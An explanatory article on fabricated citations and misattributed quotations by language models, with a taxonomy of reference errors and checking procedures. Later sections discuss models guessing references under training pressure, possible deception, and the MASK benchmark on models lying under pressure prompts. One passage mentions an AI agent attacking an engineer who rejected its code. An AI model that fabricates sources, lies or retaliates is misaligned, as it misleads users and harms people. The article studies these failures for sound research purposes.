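# Fabricated citations and misattributed quotations in language models: how to classify them and how to fix them

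## What a citation and a quotation claim

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them for literature, legal precedents and who said what. The models sometimes describe a paper that nobody wrote, give a real paper the wrong year, or cite a real paper for something it does not contain. They also sometimes invent quotations, change their wording, or credit them to the wrong person. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney whose brief contained case citations that ChatGPT had fabricated.

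### How a language model writes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In the book's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". To generate writing, a program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

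A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token, but other strings are split into more. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has more tokens than words. A surname, a page range or a DOI is also a string of tokens, and the model writes it by the same procedure as the rest of the sentence.

Decoding is the step that picks each token from the probabilities. Depending on a setting called temperature, it can take the most probable token every time or sometimes a slightly less probable one. Generation stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

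The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. They correct its errors by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. The model learns facts as well as language this way. A model that can complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has learned who wrote the book. But after pretraining alone, a model only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was told to translate "The small dog" into French and continued with "The small dog crossed the road."

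Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses. They then train it on pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one, and then on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reward a correct one. In one preference pair from the textbook, the question is "What is malaria?" The preferred response quotes a sentence from a page of the CDC, the US public health agency, and the rejected response is an admission of not knowing.

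### Recalling a reference and reading one

A trained model's weights don't change during a conversation. Without outside help, the model has only those weights and the text of the conversation to work from. *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a university lecture by Zhong, compares the model to a student who has memorised the whole library but may not open a book during the exam. The comparison is a little generous, because the lecture also describes what the model memorises as associations, which contain much less than the books themselves.

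Retrieval software fetches documents or database records and places them in the text that the model continues from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Looking up a reference requires the system, because the model may write a search command, but other software has to run the search and bring back the results.

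A model writes a reference token by token even when it has the right page in its context. Retrieval changes what the predictions depend on, but it doesn't copy the title and authors into the answer unless the designers add a separate component for that. A recalled reference can look exactly like a retrieved one in the finished answer, so telling them apart reliably requires a record of what the system fetched.

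### What a reader takes from a citation

Rao and colleagues count any link, bibliographic reference or attributed snippet used to support a claim as a citation. Readers infer several things from a citation, usually without noticing that they are separate.

A reader who sees a citation assumes that the work exists and that its title, authors, venue and year are right. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, checks both assumptions. It splits a reference into title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year, and compares each field with scholarly records. A field scores 1 if it is consistent with the record and 0 if it is not, and the five scores are multiplied, so a single mismatch makes the result 0. The matching rules are strict about titles, lenient about the form of authors' names, and allow for changes in year and venue when a preprint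 later appears in a journal. A reference is labelled "fake" if no record exists or if the product is 0. This rule is sensible for screening references but less useful for repairing them, because a nonexistent paper and a real paper with the wrong venue get the same label.

Many references also carry an identifier, a code or address that should lead to one particular work. It may be a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), a PubMed number for a medical article, or a web link. Readers assume that it leads to the work described in the reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of fabricated citations at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a reference whose identifier does not. The reference lists five authors and a paper on few-shot learning, but its preprint number leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who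 clicks the link sees a working page and may not check whether it shows the cited paper.

Citing a source for a sentence also implies that the source supports it. Penders (2018), in *Ten simple rules for responsible referencing*, advises citing in accordance with content, and argues that the only way to know whether a paper supports a claim is to read it in full. Support also comes in degrees, and a citation can mislead without being false. Penders describes the "Trojan citation", in which an author cites a paper for a minor detail and so hides that its main finding anticipates the author's own. Looking up the title will not reveal these problems, so the CiteTracer framework, which *MuninAI* (2026) summarises, separates whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim.

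The last assumption, which the writer never states, is that he or she consulted the work. Hufton (2025), in *Cite what you read, read what you cite*, an editorial in *Patterns*, argues that readers should be able to assume this and that authors should say when it isn't true. The assumption also covers the version cited. An author who read only the preprint but cites the journal article has cited something unread, and the conclusions may have changed in peer review.

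Hufton is writing about human authors, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a model to have "read" a paper in its pretraining corpus. But we can clearly answer the narrower question of whether the system gave the model the document when the model wrote the citation. If the system did not, a reader who assumes somebody opened the paper and found the passage is mistaken, even if the reference is accurate.

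### What a reader takes from quotation marks

Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a magazine article by Janet Malcolm that quoted him at length. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that quotation marks generally indicate that a passage reproduces the speaker's words verbatim. They let readers judge the speaker for themselves instead of relying on the author's description. But readers do not take the quotations in an openly hypothetical conversation or a docudrama literally, and presumably the same is true of an imaginary interview that a user has asked a model to write.

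Readers initially assume that a quotation gives the exact words of the speaker or writer. In Malcolm's article, Masson says of a remark he had added to a lecture, "I don't know why I put it in." On the tape recordings, he says instead that he "really" believed it. (Malcolm maintained that she had not recorded all their conversations and had taken notes of the others.) How exact the words must be depends on the purpose. For libel, the Court looked for a material change in meaning and declined to treat every change beyond grammar and syntax as a falsehood, since reporters have to tidy up speech. Hufton applies a stricter standard to authors quoting a paper, and asks that the quotation match the cited version exactly. The stricter standard seems right for written sources, because the text is fixed and easy to copy.

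The reader also assumes that this speaker said the words, and checking whether the words are true does not confirm that. The Court supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody had made up the line about the Beatles being more popular than Jesus, which *Time* attributed to John Lennon. In that case, the false attribution could have injured Lennon whether or not the comparison was accurate.

Readers also assume that the quoted words appear in the source the writer names, and that they meant there what they seem to mean in the quotation. The Court observed that even an exact quotation can distort meaning when taken out of context, and the case included a possible example. In the article, Masson recounts how a senior colleague urged him to keep silent because it was "the honorable thing to do", and immediately adds, "Well, he had the wrong man." On the tape, Masson's account of the plea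 continues with the prospect that the others might take him back in a few years, and he makes the remark only after that. Masson did say the words, but he argued that they answered something quite different from the appeal to honour.

### One example, one fault at a time

Suppose a model writes the following, in which every name is invented:

> Okafor and Lind found that nurses make more dosing errors on a third consecutive night shift ("Fatigue and Dosing on Night Wards," *Journal of Ward Medicine*, 2014, with a DOI). Okafor writes in the paper that "by the third night the arithmetic goes first."

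We assume that all of this is correct and that the system fetched the paper before the model wrote. Each row below changes one fact, and the rest stay true in every row except the first.

| What the reader assumes | What is the case instead |
|---|---|
| The work exists | Okafor, Lind and the journal are real, but nobody wrote this paper |
| Its details are right | The paper came out in 2011 and has a third author |
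| The identifier leads to it | The DOI opens an article on hospital lighting |
| It supports the sentence | The paper found no difference between the first night and the third |
| The writer consulted it | The system fetched nothing, and the model wrote both sentences from its weights |
| These are the words | Okafor wrote that "mental arithmetic is the first skill to suffer" |
| This person said them | The sentence is in the paper, but Okafor is quoting a ward sister |
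| They are in this source | Okafor said it in a radio interview, and the paper does not contain it |
| The context is the same | The sentence is a joke in the acknowledgements about the authors' own late nights |

The other assumptions about the work depend on the first row. If the paper doesn't exist, it has no correct year or DOI. The reference still looks plausible, and the finding about nurses may still be true. In the row on consultation, everything the reader can see is correct, but the model presented the work as consulted without having had it in front of it.

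### The word "hallucination"

All of these faults are usually called "hallucination". The term comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus (*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, 2026). *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes its later uses. Researchers in machine translation used it for output unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summarization, it meant any passage in a summary that the input document did not support, even if the passage was true. After general-purpose models arrived, people began to use it for almost any fluent falsehood.

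The older senses of "hallucination" are still in use, so two researchers can disagree about whether the same answer is one. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When the user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual questions might not. Likewise, a correct reference that appears in none of the retrieved documents is a hallucination by the standard used for summaries, but a right answer by the standard used for factual questions.

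Some critics object to the word "hallucination" because, they argue, a model does not misperceive anything and simply produces text without regard to its truth. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of researchers in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that fill a gap in memory without intent to deceive.

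Kim and colleagues keep the old word but restrict it to incorrect answers that the model gives without any sign of doubt. They then repeat the question with different phrasings, instructions and decoding settings, without adding hints. If any variant produces the correct answer, the knowledge is accessible, and changing the prompt or decoding may be enough. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, the likely remedy is outside knowledge or retraining. They acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of variants. The test also assumes a question with a known correct answer, so it suits "In what year did this paper appear?" much better than "Give me a source for this."

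Still, the test shows why a single word is not enough, because two errors that look identical can need different repairs. The same is true of links. When a link fails, Rao and colleagues look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If there is one, the page once existed, and the remedy is a fresher search index or a check of links after the answer is written. If there is none, they count the link as invented, and the system has to get better at generating links or at tying them to what it retrieved. The archive is incomplete, so some real pages are counted as invented. In the nurses example, a database lookup would catch the wrong year and the stray DOI, but it would miss the problem with the paper that found no difference between the nights, because somebody has to read the paper to notice it. The reference that is right in every field, though the system never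 opened the paper, is not a hallucination by Kim and colleagues' definition, because nothing in it is incorrect.

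## Sorting a wrong citation or quotation by what is wrong in it

A checker who has the model's answer but no log of what the system fetched can still establish most of what is wrong with a reference or quotation, using a few databases and access to the sources. These checks won't show whether the system consulted the source, and usually won't show where the error came from.

The order of the checks matters, and opening the DOI should not come first, since a working link is falsely reassuring.

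### Questions to ask of a reference

1. Does it contain unfinished text? An author called "Firstname Lastname", or a preprint number ending in "XXXX", is left over from a template. Nobody can have read such a reference carefully, but the work may still exist, so the other questions still apply.
2. Does a real work have this title? Search for the exact title, then for its most distinctive words, since models often paraphrase. If nothing turns up, search for the authors together with the venue and year. A paper by the same people with a similar title is probably the one that the model garbled, and the reference then has a metadata error in its title. If no search turns up a work that fits, the reference is a fabrication.
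3. Did these authors write it? Compare the whole list, because the first name is often right when the others are not.
4. Does the identifier lead to this work? Open it and compare titles. If it opens something else, there is an identifier mismatch.
5. Do the year, venue, volume and pages belong to some version of the work? If they don't, there is a metadata error.
6. Does the work support the sentence? Only reading it will tell. If it doesn't, the citation is unsupported.

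A reference can fail several of these questions, and each failure is worth recording. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply references missing from biomedical passages. One model gave the exact title of a published study of fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A checker who searched only for the title would have accepted the reference.

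Finding a title in an index doesn't prove that the paper exists. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined nearly 18,000 papers from language technology conferences and found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which more than one published paper had cited. The checker therefore has to follow an index entry to the publisher's page, the proceedings or the text itself.

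An empty search doesn't prove much by itself either. Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes, and OpenAlex alone turned up 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature. Blog posts and code repositories may be in no scholarly index at all. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) puts sources like these in a separate "potential" class, along with nickname variants and page numbers that no public record gives. A checker needs a class like this for unresolved cases, or it will count obscure works as fabrications.

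The question about year and venue also produces false alarms. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, point out that citing the preprint of a paper that later appeared at a conference is not an error. Of the 997 papers they sampled, 134 had more than one version that an author could properly cite, including close to half of those in quantum computing. A reference that mixes details from two versions is still wrong.

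Sometimes a citation has to be checked against the user's request. Rao and Callison-Burch found entries in which the title, authors and venue were all wrong, as if the model had substituted another entry for the one they had asked for. If the substitute is a real paper, the reference looks correct to anyone who hasn't seen the request.

### An invented paper made of real parts

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that groups customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (CLV is customer lifetime value). It listed the authors as Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, and gave the source as the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10.

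The reference has no unfinished text, and its format is correct. No paper has this title, but a genuine one begins with "RFM and CLV:". Checking the other details helps show whether the title is just a garbled version of that one. Niimi traces the names Chitturi and Raghunathan to a second study and the journal's name to a third. The rest of the title and the numbers seem to have no source.

The reference is a fabrication, because the three searches turn up three different things and no single paper matches the whole reference. Each result is real, so a hurried checker might take any one of them as reassurance.

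Another of Niimi's examples is a reference to "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention". The model invented the co-authors, journal, volume and page numbers, but the title and first author belong to one real paper. Copying that paper's record would correct the whole reference, so this is a metadata error even though most of the reference is wrong. The number of wrong fields is therefore a poor guide to the kind of error.

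### Ansari's five classes

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 references from 53 papers, with a short note on what a human checker found wrong in each. They came from a scan of 4,841 papers by GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, by Samar Ansari, sorts these 100 references, giving each a primary code for its most noticeable fault and a secondary code for another.

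| Class | What it covers | Primary code | Secondary code | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No part matches a real work | 66 | 1 | Fabricated reference |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented parts together | 27 | 3 | Metadata error or fabricated reference |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier that belongs to another work | 4 | 29 | Identifier mismatch |
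| Placeholder hallucination | Unfinished template text | 2 | 4 | None, since the work may or may not exist |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that no real work has | 1 | 63 | Fabricated reference |

Partial attribute corruption is the awkward class because its errors need different repairs. One of Ansari's examples is a reference to a real paper on language-model reasoning, "MuSR", which leaves out two authors, adds one, and gives the wrong conference and year. Anyone can fix it from the paper's record. In another, nine authors who did write a paper together in 2020 are credited with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", and the journal, volume and pages are also wrong. No such paper exists, so there is no record to correct the reference from. The Chitturi reference would belong in this class too, since total fabrication requires no overlap with a real work.

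Semantic hallucination is hard to separate from total fabrication. An invented reference normally has an invented title, and a model writing about video avatars will invent a title about video avatars. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 have semantic hallucination as their secondary code. The label helps explain why reviewers didn't notice the fabrication, but a checker learns nothing new from it about what is wrong.

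Ansari's main finding is that all 100 references were wrong in several ways at once. Many clearly were, but the figure had to be 100% because the method required two codes for every reference. Ansari also did all the coding alone, so there are no second coder's results to compare. The secondary codes are still useful because they record faults that are easy to overlook. A misdirected identifier is the most obvious problem in only 4 references, but 33 have one if both codes count. A checker who recorded only the most obvious fault would miss most of them.

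*Hallucination Detector* (2026) gives some support for the overall split. It describes a program that compared the same 100 references with the Semantic Scholar database and marked 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partly matching. Ansari's counts were 66 and 27. Similar totals do not show that the program and Ansari classified each reference the same way, and the program's developers do not claim that they did.

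*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) classes only 6.0% of hallucinated citations as outright fabrications, 58.3% as probably real, 31% as near misses and 4.7% as "distant chimeras", which seem to be loosely inspired by real work. It concludes that models mostly distort real references, whereas Ansari concludes that they mostly invent references. The two studies started from different kinds of material. GPTZero's definition excludes mistakes that a person might plausibly have made, such as misspellings and dead links, so many milder errors never reached Ansari. Quoting either study's percentage without saying what it is a percentage of would be a mistake.

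Even when a reference is a total fabrication, the writer may have meant to cite a real paper. Ansari describes one reference, to "Mineclip" by Mehdi Azabou and others, as invented details combined with somebody else's preprint number. The researchers who had cited it later told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 preprint by Azabou and different co-authors. Nobody could have confidently identified that paper from the reference alone. The reference was still a fabrication, because the work it described does not exist, but asking the researchers turned out to be the quickest way to repair it.

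Ansari also found one of the fabricated references in an earlier preprint and suggests that a model learned it from there. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present NFL-BA (near-field light bundle adjustment), so they look like two versions of one project. The researchers may instead have reused their own reference list.

### Where a metadata error becomes a fabrication

Under most definitions, citing a real paper with the wrong year is a metadata error, but a real title with another paper's authors is harder to classify. One of the NeurIPS references credits "DeepFM", a real paper on predicting which links people will click, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba at a 2015 conference. The authors, conference and year come from a different real paper, in which Kingma and Ba introduced a method for training neural networks.

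Researchers would disagree about this reference. Topaz and colleagues judge fabrication by the title alone, so they would not call it fabricated. Niimi also relies mainly on the title and would presumably call it partly hallucinated. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, would count it as hallucinated because they include any reference whose work does not exist or whose author list is substantially wrong, though they disregard differences in venue and year. Sakai and colleagues, who require at least two mismatches among details such as title, authors, venue and pages, would also count it. So would Li and colleagues, but they would also count a reference in which only the year is wrong.

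There are decent reasons to treat authors differently from years. A paper's year and venue can legitimately change as it moves from preprint to journal, while its authors mostly stay the same. A wrong author list also takes credit from the people who did the work and may give it to others, which a wrong year doesn't do. The repairs differ too, since a wrong year can be fixed by checking the record, but with the DeepFM reference someone first has to decide which of two papers the writer meant.

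One objection is that "substantially wrong" has no natural cutoff. In the NeurIPS references, Shmatko and colleagues found real papers cited with three authors right and one added, with only the first author right, with a single surname right, and with no author right. Any cutoff among these looks arbitrary. Relying on the title doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide how much paraphrase to allow. Topaz and colleagues and Sakai and colleagues both use a similarity score of 0.9 to pick out candidates, then check them by hand.

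Counting a wrong author list as a fabrication can change the results a great deal. Among the references for which Topaz and colleagues could confirm a real title and a matching identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. If all of these wrong author lists counted as fabrications, there would be about 3,600 more fabricated references, and the share of fabricated responses would rise from 55.4% to about 70%. The 70% figure is an upper limit, since some of the lists presumably contain only a small error.

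GPTZero instead classifies errors by whether a person might plausibly have made them. For example, it counts "Deep leaning" for "Deep learning" as a flaw, but a made-up author, Samuel LeCun Jackson, as a hallucination. This test is useful for catching careless use of AI but less useful for sorting errors, because it depends on a guess about their cause. Sakai and colleagues give the example of a real report on AI safety that appears in scholarly databases without its first author. A person who copies that entry in good faith gets an author list that looks like a model's mistake.

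The exact cutoff is a convention, but that doesn't make the distinction useless. A workable rule is that a reference has a metadata error if one real work has both its title, perhaps paraphrased, and at least one of its listed authors, however many other details are wrong. Otherwise, the reference is a fabrication. This rule gives sensible answers for MuSR, the Chitturi reference and DeepFM. It works less well for a reference with a real title and entirely invented authors, which counts as a fabrication even though a title search immediately finds the obvious replacement.

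It is therefore better to record the result for each field, not only the final label. Li and colleagues have separate codes for a wrong title, author list, venue, year and identifier, so anyone who would classify the references differently can recount them. When a reference combines two real papers, the sentence citing it often shows which one the writer needed. The DeepFM reference appeared in a paper about learning users' preferences, where a model for predicting clicks fits much better than a general training method.

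### Questions to ask of a quotation

Similar questions apply to quotations, but quotations are harder to sort because they have no fields to compare and much of what people say goes unrecorded.

1. Does the speaker exist, and hold the position that the text gives?
2. Does any record contain these words, or words close to them?
3. Is the wording exact?
4. Did this person say or write it?
5. Does it appear in the source that the text names?
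6. Does it mean the same thing in its original setting?

In 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts within two months, among them "Caitlin Chin" and "Mikko Kopponen". None of them exists. After EFF contacted the site, the site published a story quoting an executive director who doesn't exist either. A staff list is enough to settle such cases without searching for the words, since a person who doesn't exist can't have said them. EFF doesn't claim to know that the site used AI, and the quotations alone can't show whether it did.

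More often, a real person is quoted as saying something they never said. On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had attacked an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words attributed to him, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*. Two days later the site replaced the story with an *Editor's Note* (2026), which acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotations. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* confirms these dates. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) names the tools as ChatGPT and an experimental program based on Claude Code, though the entry's summary is AI-generated and perhaps not the best authority.

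Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI published in May 2026, has similar problems. It quotes the journalist Kara Swisher as writing that a sophisticated language model "is like a mirror". FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) reproduces her reply to the *New York Times* that she "never said that". NDTV's *Book About 'AI Truth' Exposed For Containing Fake AI-Hallucinated Quotes* reports more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations in the book. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and said he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing.

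In both cases the speaker's denial was the strongest evidence. A search that finds nothing can only raise suspicion, because the person may have said the words in an unrecorded interview. A denial can also be wrong, since people forget what they have said. But when neither the speaker nor the writer can point to a source, it is safe to treat the quotation as invented.

The New York Times (2026) reports that another person quoted in Rosenbaum's book said of the phrase attributed to them, "One might say that about my work, without the quotation marks". As far as they knew, they had never used the phrase, so it was acceptable as a paraphrase but false as a quotation. An altered quotation has an original sentence that the checker can compare it with. A quotation that only sums up a person's general view is invented, even if the person agrees with it.

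Long before language models, people were altering and misattributing quotations, and models learn from text that repeats the results. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans built to test whether models repeat popular falsehoods, has a category for misquotations. Some familiar examples show how the kinds differ:

- The wording is wrong in "Play it again, Sam". In *Casablanca*, Ilsa says "Play it, Sam."
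- The speaker is wrong when people credit Voltaire with the line about defending to the death your right to say something. Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote it in a 1906 book, as a summary of his attitude.
- The source is wrong when people quote "Elementary, my dear Watson" from Conan Doyle's stories. Sherlock Holmes says it in films, but in none of the stories.

An empty search suggests that a quotation is invented, but a search for a misattributed one brings up thousands of pages that repeat the same mistake. Those pages are no better as evidence than a Google Scholar entry for a paper that does not exist. A checker needs to find the earliest available source and see whether it contains the words.

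Missing context is the hardest error to detect, because the words, the speaker and the source are all correct. Searching for Jeffrey Masson's remark about "the wrong man" would only have confirmed that he said it. To find the error, someone had to listen to what came before the remark on the tape.

| Kind | Telltale sign | Check that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | No work has the title, or the parts match different real works | Follow every lead to the publisher's record or the text, and ask the writer for a copy if none fits |
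| Metadata error | The title and at least one author match one real work, but other details differ | Compare each field with the record of every published version |
| Identifier mismatch | The link works but opens an unfamiliar title | Open the identifier and compare title and authors |
| Unsupported citation | The work is on the right subject, but its abstract does not mention the claim | Read the relevant part of the work |
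| Invented speaker | Nobody of that name appears anywhere else in that position | Ask the organisation or consult its staff list |
| Invented quotation | A search finds the words only in the text under examination or in copies of it | Ask the speaker, and ask the writer for the recording or document |
| Altered quotation | Versions with slightly different wording are in circulation | Compare with the original text or recording |
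| Misattributed quotation, wrong person | Websites credit the line to several people, or to someone famous without a source | Find the earliest known appearance and see who wrote or said it |
| Misattributed quotation, wrong source | The person did say it, but the text gives no page or time | Search the full text of the named source |
| Quotation out of context | A short, striking sentence with nothing before or after it | Read or listen to the passage around it |

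## Deciding whether the failure is one of correctness or of behaviour

Suppose two answers cite the same paper with the same wrong year. In the first case, the system fetched the paper's database record, which had the wrong year. In the second, the system fetched nothing, and the model filled in a year that fitted the format. A checker would record the same metadata error both times, but preventing the next one means fixing the database in the first case and the model's behaviour in the second.

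A correctness failure is a citation or quotation that is wrong, regardless of what information the model had. A behaviour failure is a citation or quotation that the model presented as known or consulted without a basis for doing so, even if it turned out to be right. A citation or quotation can involve either failure, both or neither.

| | The citation is right | The citation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
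| The model had a basis | The system fetched a sound record and the model copied it. Nothing needs fixing, though the system should keep a log so that others can confirm it. | The system fetched a faulty record and the model copied it. Correct the record or compare it with a second database. Training the model to decline wouldn't help. |
| The model had no basis | The model guessed, and the guess matched a real paper. The reference can stay once somebody has checked it, but the system should look references up or label them as unchecked. | The model guessed, and no such paper exists. Remove or replace the reference, and change the system so that it looks references up or declines to give them. |

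Sakai and colleagues found an AI safety report listed in scholarly databases without its first author. A system that retrieved this faulty record and copied it accurately would repeat the omission.

A lucky guess is harder to notice because nothing in the answer is wrong. In an online discussion titled *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, one participant had asked a chatbot for quotations from a PDF and received only invented ones, even after insisting on real ones. Another tried the request on the paid version of ChatGPT, which gave one short line that was in the PDF. Asked for something longer, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read the file. If that was true, the model had recalled the line from its training. The quotation was correct, but the user had good reason to think it came from the file and would probably have trusted the next one too.

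### What counts as a basis

The evidence required for a citation depends on what the model writes. If the model writes that it checked the paper, only a log showing that the system fetched the paper is sufficient evidence. If it only gives a reference, reliable memory is enough. A model that gives the right details of a famous paper every time has a basis for citing it, but not for saying that it opened the paper.

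A model can recall its training data accurately and still be wrong. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, distinguish text that is grounded in the training data from text that is correct. Their example is the false claim that people use only 10% of their brains, which a model could have learned from many web pages. The misquotation "Play it again, Sam" is the same kind of error. A model that repeats it has failed on correctness, but it had about as good a basis as most people who repeat it.

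A model may also have a basis for some parts of a reference but not others. In Niimi's "Mega" example, the model presumably had some basis for the real title and none for the invented page numbers, yet it stated both equally confidently.

### Four explanations of an invented reference

People who agree that a model had no basis for a reference still disagree about why it wrote one.

One explanation is that the model never learned the reference, or learned it too weakly to recall, and can't tell its own invention from a real paper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 OpenAI preprint, argues that false statements will arise in pretraining wherever a model cannot distinguish them from facts. To support this explanation, one would have to show that the model does no better than chance at separating its invented references from its real ones. But missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why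 the model writes a reference instead of stating that it has none.

The second explanation addresses this by treating fabrication as guessing under pressure to answer. The same preprint argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If so, the same model should invent fewer references when its developers stop penalising "I don't know", even though it has learned no new facts.

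Scott Alexander's essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) compares the model to a student who writes a fake essay to fool a teacher. His original title called the guesses lies, partly because researchers had seen features associated with deception become active in models that were making things up, but friends talked him out of it. They were probably right, because people's brain activity can also differ between true and false memories that they endorse equally. An internal difference therefore doesn't show that the speaker is aware of it.

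The third explanation is indifference to truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In a passage that the blog Language Log reproduces under the title *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he explains that bullshit need not be false. The bullshitter misrepresents his "enterprise", meaning what he is up to. Of the four explanations, this is the closest to a behaviour failure as defined here, because a lucky guess presented as a finding is bullshit even though it is true.

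Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They reject both "lying" and "hallucinating" because they think both require some concern with the truth. They also distinguish soft bullshit from hard. Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that soft bullshit is anything produced without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to their paper, says they consider ChatGPT's output at least soft bullshit and possibly hard.

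*Machine Bullshit* (2025) goes further and treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. It also introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth. A measure is needed because fluent falsehoods alone are weak evidence of indifference. The relevant evidence is whether a model asserts a reference just as firmly when its own answers to other questions suggest that the reference is invented. A drop in invented references would not rule out indifference either. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the share of invented titles fell from 73.6% for GPT-3 to 46.8% for GPT-4, but a model that has memorised more papers will be right more often even if nothing in it favours true references over plausible ones.

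The last explanation, that some cases are deception, needs the most evidence. It requires showing that the model represented the reference as false, or at least as made up, and that it produced the reference so that the user would accept it. Wrong references alone are not enough evidence of this, however many there are.

The first three explanations can all be true at once, since a model may lack a reference, guess because its training rewarded guessing, and have nothing that makes it check. Deception is different because it requires the model to have information that contradicts what it wrote.

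### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Testing for deception requires establishing what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. This definition avoids the question of whether models believe things in the human sense.

Each of their 1,500 or so examples concerns a simple proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test then has three steps:

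1. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic task in which a false statement would serve some other goal. They record the model's statement, S.
2. They ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms, with two further questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B.
3. Another model matches S and B to values of the proposition, and a program compares them with each other and with the truth, T.

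The model is inaccurate if its belief (B) differs from the truth (T), and it lies if its statement (S) differs from its belief. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 9% and writes 9% under pressure is inaccurate but honest. If a model avoids the question or shows no consistent belief, the researchers record this separately rather than as a lie.

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Of the ten models for which they list a lying rate, Grok 2 had the highest, at 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lowest, at 26.6%. These models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and the rates apply to prompts that people wrote to elicit lies, not to everyday use. The automatic pipeline also agreed with human labels in only 86.4% of 150 checked examples. Still, the results are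 a good reason not to assume that a more accurate model will be more honest.

The method gives three possible results for an invented reference. If the model consistently answers, in neutral conditions, that the paper doesn't exist, and it meant the user to believe the reference, then citing it was a lie by this definition. If it consistently answers that the paper exists, it was honest but wrong. If its answers vary, it has no belief about whether the paper exists, and MASK would not count the reference as a lie.

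I expect many invented references to fall into the third group, though MASK doesn't test this. They are still behaviour failures, because the model had no basis for presenting the paper as known. A good honesty score on MASK therefore wouldn't show that a model rarely invents references. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the benchmark's six categories does test whether models invent or manipulate statistics, and another tests whether they stand by a falsehood they have already produced.

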